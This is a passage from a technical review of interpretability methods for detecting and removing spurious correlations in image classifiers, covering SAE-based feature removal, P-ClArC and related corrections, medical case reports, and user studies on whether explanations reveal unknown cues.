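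A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then inspects the highest-scoring features. It receives the five passages that activate each feature most and the five words that the feature promotes most, and it rates how closely the feature relates to each concept on a scale from 0 to 4. The procedure removes features that the model rates as unrelated to the intended task. To compare results across datasets and models, Karvonen and colleagues normalise the accuracy:

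$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

The three accuracies are those of the classifier after removal, the classifier before removal, and a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means that removal did not improve accuracy, and a score of 1 means that it raised accuracy to that of the classifier trained on the intended concept. Calculated from the profession accuracies in the original biography experiment, the scores are 0.86 for SHIFT without retraining, 0.69 for concept bottleneck probing and 0.44 for removing neurons.

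Karvonen and colleagues refined the automatic judge's instructions on 60 examples that they had labelled by hand. The judge's agreement with their ratings was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its typical mistake was to rate a related feature as unrelated, which can lead the procedure to delete a feature that the classifier legitimately needs.

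Better SAEs made removal more effective. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, two newer designs clearly outperformed the standard one. They did best when roughly 20 to 100 features were active at a time. The original experiment used SAEs at many places in the network, but with a newer design a single SAE could give good results.

A faster version skips the language model and selects the features that contribute most to a separate classifier for the spurious signal. This version is a sensible way to compare SAEs, but it needs labels for that signal, so it can't discover an unknown one.

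Karvonen and colleagues also devised targeted probe perturbation, which tests for collateral damage. They train one linear classifier for each of several related classes, remove the features that matter most to one classifier, and compare the damage to it with the damage to the others. The test requires no planted correlation, so it works on any text dataset with several classes.

Both tests suggest that removing one feature at a time may not be enough. The main experiments removed up to 50 features, and larger models required more removals before differences between SAEs became visible. If an analyst deletes only the highest-ranked feature and sees little change, the concept may still matter, because the network may spread it over dozens of features.

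### Projection with true and automatic labels

If an analyst already knows the spurious feature, the simplest removal method is Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. It learns a concept direction $v$ of length one from labelled examples and replaces the amount of the concept in every activation with a typical amount:

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - z)$$

Here $z$ is the average activation of examples without the spurious feature. For waterbirds, the projection would give every picture the amount of "water" that is normal for a picture with a land background. It applies to every input and every class.

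Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC with four other methods in April 2026, under conditions meant to resemble medical ones. Eight of their nine tasks used images of artificial squares, faces, or tissue samples from two hospitals, with only 800 images for training and 200 for validation. In these tasks, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of the examples of one or both classes, so each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth task used a somewhat larger set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size was a misleading clue to maturity.

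Two of the competing methods were DFR and Group DRO. The third, RR-ClArC, uses the same kind of concept direction as P-ClArC, but retrains the network to ignore the concept instead of removing it from the activations. The retraining penalizes the squared slope of the network's output along $v$. The fourth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters training pictures until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

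The table shows averages, in percent, calculated from their results. The last two columns cover only the five tasks for which Delzer and Bender also obtained usable group labels automatically.

| Method | Mean over groups, nine tasks | Worst group, nine tasks | Worst group, five tasks, true labels | Worst group, five tasks, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
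| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 | 44.0 | 38.6 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 52.0 | 41.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 84.1 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.1 |

With true labels, P-ClArC improved the mean over groups on every task. But Delzer and Bender retrained the later layers after the projection, so the gains do not come from removal alone. Computing the direction took seconds, and the whole correction usually took a minute or two.

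P-ClArC was least effective for gender in CelebA. Even with correct gender labels, it raised the mean over groups by less than two points in both versions of the task. The use of small patches may therefore not be the only reason the gradient probe's concepts matched gender weakly. A single direction might not be enough to capture gender in these networks.

The comparison's setup favours some methods over others. CFKD needs no group labels, but here a network trained on balanced data replaced the human expert as its teacher. DFR normally uses fresh data, but here it had to reuse pictures that most of the networks already classified perfectly, which left it little to learn from. Each task also had only one starting network, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

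The automatic labels came from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap of the regions that influenced each prediction and groups similar heatmaps together. It worked almost perfectly for the squares, where the spurious feature was background brightness. For faces with a watermark of varying opacity, it assigned 30 pictures to a minority group that had 10, and only 20% of those labels were correct. For gender, it found no usable grouping. It often grouped the faces by background colour instead, which was also among the gradient probe's concepts for "not blond".

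Standard clustering algorithms almost never separated the groups correctly, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, even for the successful groupings. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced the results.

Poor labels weakened P-ClArC and could make it harmful. On one version of the tissue task, worst-group accuracy was 42.1% without correction. P-ClArC raised it to 65.3% with true labels but lowered it to 32.2% with automatic labels. Mean accuracy over groups still rose by about one point with automatic labels, so the mean alone would have hidden the drop.

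### Choosing settings with two examples per group

P-ClArC's results depend on the layer at which it removes the concept, the class that supplies the examples, how it learns the direction, and whether it first averages activations over the image. From 156 combinations of 13 layers, two classes, two kinds of direction and three ways of handling position, Delzer and Bender selected the one with the highest mean over groups on the validation set.

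If a minority group has two validation pictures, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One picture changes the mean over the four groups by 12.5 points, which is more than P-ClArC's average improvement. A corrected network that classifies only half of a minority group correctly has a one in four chance of getting both pictures right. With so many combinations to try, some will probably score very well by luck.

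The wrong choices were easy to see on the large test sets. On one CelebA task, P-ClArC worked best on the test set when it removed gender at layer 6, but layer 1 looked best on the validation images. For the squares, whose features are much simpler, the best layer on the validation set was also the best on the test set.

More minority examples help, but they may not be enough. Selection still went wrong on the follicle data, which had far larger minority groups. With true labels, the version selected on the validation set used a direction learned by a linear classifier and averaged 76.6% across groups on the test set. Replacing only that direction with the difference between average activations would have given 81.1%. With automatic labels, the selected version reached 78.3%, which was better than with true labels even though the automatic labels were less accurate. RR-ClArC was even less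 predictable on this task. With automatic labels, its validation scores had no useful relationship to its test scores, and the version that Delzer and Bender selected did worse than the uncorrected network.

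## Case reports and user studies: errors whose cause is not known in advance

Most of the experiments described so far began with a cue that the experimenters had planted or labelled. An analyst with an unfamiliar classifier has no known cue to check against. Case reports, in which researchers explain a classifier's mistakes on real pictures, come closer to that situation, as do studies of whether people can find a cue they haven't been told about.

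### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

Abid and colleagues' method, CCE, searches for a small set of concept changes that would correct an error. They applied it to two medical classifiers. One sorted skin photographs into 114 conditions and was right 20% of the time, about as often as the published model it was based on. Their general library had 168 concepts, and for this test they added eight more, including dark skin, skin hair, brightness and several kinds of blur. They learned the dark skin concept from 25 photographs of the darkest skin types and 25 of the lightest.

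For allergic contact dermatitis, the training set had 259 photographs of light skin, 137 of intermediate skin and 24 of dark skin. Dark skin therefore made up about 6% of the pictures of this condition, compared with 14% of the whole dataset. Abid and colleagues then looked at 24 misclassified test photographs of the condition on dark skin. In 23 of them, dark skin was among the three concepts with the largest negative scores, which means that reducing it would help to correct the error. (The two counts of 24 are hard to reconcile. The random split put 80% of the pictures in the training set, so 24 training pictures should have left only about six for testing.)

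The result suggests that the classifier's output depends on skin colour, but it is hard to tell how unusual 23 out of 24 is. CCE can remove only concepts that are present, and Abid and colleagues had selected these pictures because they showed dark skin. It would help to know how often dark skin ranks this high for conditions with a better balance of skin types in training. The classifier also gets four out of five pictures wrong overall, so it would probably have made many of these errors on light skin too.

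The other classifier detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. It was trained only on front and back views from one hospital, then tested on images from another hospital that included side views. Its average AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.903 at the first hospital and 0.779 at the second. Abid and colleagues randomly selected 150 misclassified side views, and in all of them "lateral view" had the largest negative score of any concept.

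These 150 results may be little more than a single finding. If the concept changes enter just before a linear final layer, as they did in the animal experiments, removing "lateral view" shifts the pneumothorax score in the same direction for every picture. A shift in one direction can correct only missed cases or only false alarms, so all 150 errors would have to be of the same kind. That would be a real fault, but it could be described by one number, the size of the shift. The test also used few clinical concepts: two camera positions, two other conditions, gender and age under 24.

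A dermatologist confirmed that the explanations were plausible reasons why the skin photographs were hard to classify. The X-ray result matched a cardiologist's expectation that a model trained without side views might fail on them. These opinions support the plausibility of the explanations but do not show that the named concepts caused the errors. Stronger evidence would come from retraining the classifiers with more photographs of dark skin or with side-view X-rays, and checking whether these errors became rarer.

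Abid and colleagues had also supplied both of the top-ranked concepts beforehand, and they knew that the X-ray training set had no side views. The cases show that CCE can support an existing suspicion, but not that it would have prompted one. In the skin experiment, CCE sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan", perhaps because these directions resemble certain skin textures. Abid and colleagues say that a practitioner can easily discard such suggestions when more relevant concepts have larger scores, but this would be harder if the library had no concept for dark skin.

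### A blue bird, a ball game and a cat

More recent case reports examine individual mistakes by classifiers trained on ImageNet. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) asked in *CE-FAM* why a ResNet-50 had labelled an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, as a goldfinch. Their method trains a side branch on the classifier's activations to imitate CLIP, an image-and-text model. The similarity between the branch's output and a word such as "yellow" is the concept score, and the gradient of that score shows which channels of the network carry the concept.

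To measure a concept's contribution to a class, they replace the values of up to about 20 of these channels, one after another, with the layer's average and record how far the class's probability falls. Because they use gradients only to select the channels and measure the effect by replacement, they avoid the error that comes from extrapolating a slope over a large change.

Yellow had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", so suppressing it made the correct class more likely. Kuroki and Yamasaki then masked the yellow regions of the photograph, patch by patch, and the classifier switched to the correct answer. This is direct evidence that something in those regions caused the error, but a mask hides shapes and textures as well as colour. Turning the yellow regions grey would test the effect of colour better, and masking equally large regions elsewhere would provide a control.

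Even if yellow did cause the error, it would not be a spurious concept here, because goldfinches are yellow. This case is more like the zebra with faint stripes than the gull in the bamboo. Kuroki and Yamasaki also chose the candidate concepts, a set of animal attributes, in advance. They warn that irrelevant concepts add noise if the list is too long.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds a new network whose class scores split exactly into concept contributions, rather than explaining an existing network. An SAE sits inside the network, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct cannot influence the result. These layers are designed so that, for any given input, their output is a weighted sum of the concepts' activities, with weights that depend on the input. A concept's contribution is its activity times its weight.

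This weight differs from a gradient because it leaves out how the weight would change if the activity changed. For example, if $x^2$ is written as $x \cdot x$, with one factor as the weight and the other as the activity, then at $x = 3$ the contribution is 9, which is exactly the output. The gradient is 6, and multiplying it by the activity gives 18. With several concepts, contributions that sum exactly to the output may not exactly predict the effect of removing one concept, because removing it can change the weights of the others.

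Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used FaCT to examine a basketball picture that the network had classified as volleyball. Four concepts contributed to both class scores: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. One other concept contributed only to "volleyball", and one only to "basketball". The shared concepts show why the two classes are easy to confuse, but not why "volleyball" scored higher. A concept that adds the same amount to both scores does not affect which is higher. The published contributions are percentages of each class's total positive support, so equal percentages may be different amounts. The difference between a concept's raw contributions to the two scores would explain the error more directly.

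The FaCT paper tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance, using eight pictures from each of 50 classes. Class scores fell faster when concepts were ranked by FaCT's contributions than when they were ranked by gradients or by an older method based on random deletions. The paper reports no such test for the basketball picture, where deleting the volleyball-only concept and rerunning the network would have been a simple check.

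Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, traced an error through several layers of a ResNet-50. The network predicted "boxer", a dog breed, for a picture labelled "tiger cat". Their method clusters activations at each layer and treats the cluster centres as concepts. It then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each concept contributes to the concepts in a later layer.

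The resulting graph had two main routes, one from the lower half of the picture through striped cat faces and legs to "tiger cat", and one from the upper half to "boxer". Kim, Han and Kwak conclude that the network failed to resolve the conflict between them. If the upper half shows an actual dog, though, both answers are reasonable but the picture has only one label, and the network may have learned nothing spurious.

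They tested the links in such graphs on 100 other pictures by deleting or inserting concepts in one layer and measuring how closely activations in a later layer matched a target concept. Integrated gradients identified the influential concepts better than the other attribution methods they tried. This supports the links between layers, but it does not show that removing the boxer concepts would turn this prediction into "tiger cat". They report no such removal in their discussion of the case.

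Their other example is an attack in which they slightly altered a picture of a border collie so that the network would classify it as a sea slug. The network's final scores for the altered picture were 0.310 for "sea slug" and 0.00084 for "border collie". Attacks are useful test cases because the analyst has the same picture before and after the change. Any concept that differs between the two must have changed because of the attack, but it may not be the concept that changed the prediction.

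### Cues that nobody has mentioned

All of these explanations sound sensible, but a reader can often guess them from the picture and both labels. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help when the analyst doesn't suspect the spurious cue (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognise ten breeds of dog. To create a faulty model, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To check that the model relied on this cue, they added it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue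 and class.

Three measures compare the explanations:

- **Known spurious signal detection** applies to a faulty model and a picture with the cue. It measures how closely the explanation matches an ideal one that points only to the cue.
- **Cause for concern** compares a faulty model with a normal one on pictures without the cue. If their explanations are very similar, an analyst who has only such pictures will get no warning.
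- **False alarm** compares the two models on pictures with the cue. If their explanations are very similar, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the normal model relies on the cue.

The study's concept method was TCAV, which scores a concept by how often its slope is positive across a class. For bone age, the ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand and forearm that a radiologist would inspect. Adebayo and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the distributions of TCAV scores.

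TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when given those cues as concepts, but it did not reliably detect the blur even when given it as a concept. When TCAV was given only the ordinary concepts, its scores did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models for any of the cues. An analyst who had not thought of the tag would have seen normal-looking scores for finger joints and wrist. Tokas and colleagues later found, similarly, that the influence of a coloured block did not show up in TCAV's scores for other concepts.

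Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, especially with so few concepts. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, which highlight influential pixels. Their table for the tag doesn't clearly support this, because the test found no significant difference between normal and faulty models on pictures with the tag, and similarity is a bad sign under the false alarm measure.

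The heatmap results are clearer. Adebayo and colleagues scored each heatmap's similarity to the ideal one, with 1 meaning identical. For faulty models, the four gradient-based methods scored 0.47 to 0.88 with the tag but only 0.13 to 0.35 with the blur. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the model was normal, scoring 0.41 to 0.81 against the ideal heatmap for a faulty model. A highlighted area is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on what is there.

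These measures do not separate misclassified pictures from the rest, so they do not directly test methods that start from errors. A faulty bone-age model will probably misclassify many untagged pictures of the tagged class, and a gradient probe could correct those errors by adding the tag. But the probe could identify the tag only if its concept bank had a direction for it, and an audit set without tagged pictures would not provide one.

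### What 200 participants decided

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model and 52 of whom were unfamiliar with the field. Participants saw output from a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned randomly chosen participants about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw heatmaps, some saw TCAV scores, and others saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions.

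The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Participants without a warning did not clearly reject it, whichever explanation they saw.

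The explanations still had some effect on people who had received no warning. Their median rating of the faulty model was 3 with any of the three explanations and 4 without one, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these conditions as statistically significant. With heatmaps or TCAV, the faulty model also scored a point lower than the normal one, but with influential training pictures both models received a 3. The explanations may therefore have made people more doubtful without showing them what was wrong.

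TCAV's success also depended on the choice of concepts, because a chart of TCAV scores can reveal reliance on a tag only if someone has collected pictures of tags and tested that concept. Participants rated the model overall, so the study does not show whether they could have explained a particular mistake. Users in a hospital would also know more about their subject than most people know about dog breeds, which might help them recognise an irrelevant cue.

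### Information that people may not see

One reply is that explanations contain evidence of a hidden cue even if people do not notice it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human participant with a classifier trained to predict from an explanation whether the explained model relies on a spurious cue. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from new models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy.

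They used two datasets of simple artificial shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three cues: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The explanations were heatmaps from integrated gradients, lists of influential training images, and concept predictions from Concept Model Extraction, which reads known concepts from a network's activations.

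| Dataset and cue | Heatmaps | Influential pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5, so all three kinds of explanation contained some information about the cue. Concepts did worst in five of the six cases. They were least informative for pictures without the cue, where the scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.65. The lowest is within the margin of error of guessing. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that concepts did worse partly because a concept explanation consists of far fewer numbers than a heatmap.

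The most surprising result was on 3dshapes, where Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heatmaps that would tell a person which models were faulty. The classifier was at least 98% accurate even for pictures that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it.

Modest scores could still be useful if an auditor combined many explanations from the same model. If each judgement were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 explanations would be right about 98% of the time. But explanations from the same model probably lead to similar mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

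This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, labeled by whether each model relied on the cue, and was tested on the same cue. Someone auditing a single unfamiliar model has no such collection, and would need to know which cue to plant to build one. Training the classifier on square and stripe cues and then testing it on noise would come closer to detecting an unknown cue.

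The score also shows only that the two groups of models produced different explanations. Since their training pictures differed, some of the differences may have little to do with reliance on the cue. A control could compare two groups whose training pictures differed in some harmless way. If the classifier separated those groups just as well, a high score would be weak evidence of a fault.

### Concepts that nobody has to list

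Another reply is to discover concepts automatically, as the gradient probe, FaCT and the interlayer graphs do, so that the analyst does not have to think of the tag before testing for it. Adebayo and colleagues anticipated this idea and tested ACE, an older method that divides images into segments. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A concept that never gets its own segment is unlikely to appear in the results.

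Newer methods do not depend on segmentation, which should help with some cues. A crop from a blurred background is also blurred, so NMF could find a direction for blur if the network encodes one. Nobody seems to have repeated the tag, stripe and blur tests with the gradient probe. These tests would suit the probe well because Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the faulty models relied on the cues and the normal ones did not.

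With automatic discovery, the analyst no longer has to imagine the cue, but must recognise it in a set of pictures and decide whether it belongs to the class. FaCT provides some evidence about recognition. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable and consistent concepts were, based on the ten pictures that activated each concept most. The volunteers found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the network's individual channels. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised ratings most for concepts from early layers, by about half a point on average.

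These ratings measure whether a concept seems to have a clear meaning. A volunteer could give "jersey" a 5 without knowing whether jerseys caused the basketball error or whether a sports classifier should use them. A vague concept can also cause more errors than a clear one.

Labelling concepts with another model saves time, but the labels can mislead. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did this, the concepts for "ball" and "jersey" were labelled "balls" and "jerseys", but the one for limbs was labelled "flexible" and the one for the person in a sports shirt "rugby". These were the best of three suggestions for each concept, so someone had already looked at the pictures to choose them. An analyst who saw only the word "flexible" would learn little about why the network had confused basketball with volleyball.

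People can recognise a concept without knowing whether it is spurious, as with the ambiguous patches of long blond hair from CelebA. The earlier removal experiments didn't test whether people can make that judgement unaided, because SHIFT's judges knew what the planted signal was and CBM-HNMU's volunteers saw only concepts that the method had already selected.

Vitry and colleagues report no user study of the gradient probe, so it is unclear whether someone who has never heard of Waterbirds would conclude from the patches that the classifier relies on water.

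A study could test this by showing people the highest-ranked patches from faulty and normal classifiers, without telling them that some are faulty, and asking what, if anything, is wrong with each classifier. One comparison group should see randomly chosen concepts from the same bank, and another should see only the misclassified pictures, sorted into false negatives and false positives. The second group might find the problem without any gradients, for example by seeing that nearly all of fifty missed waterbirds are in forests.
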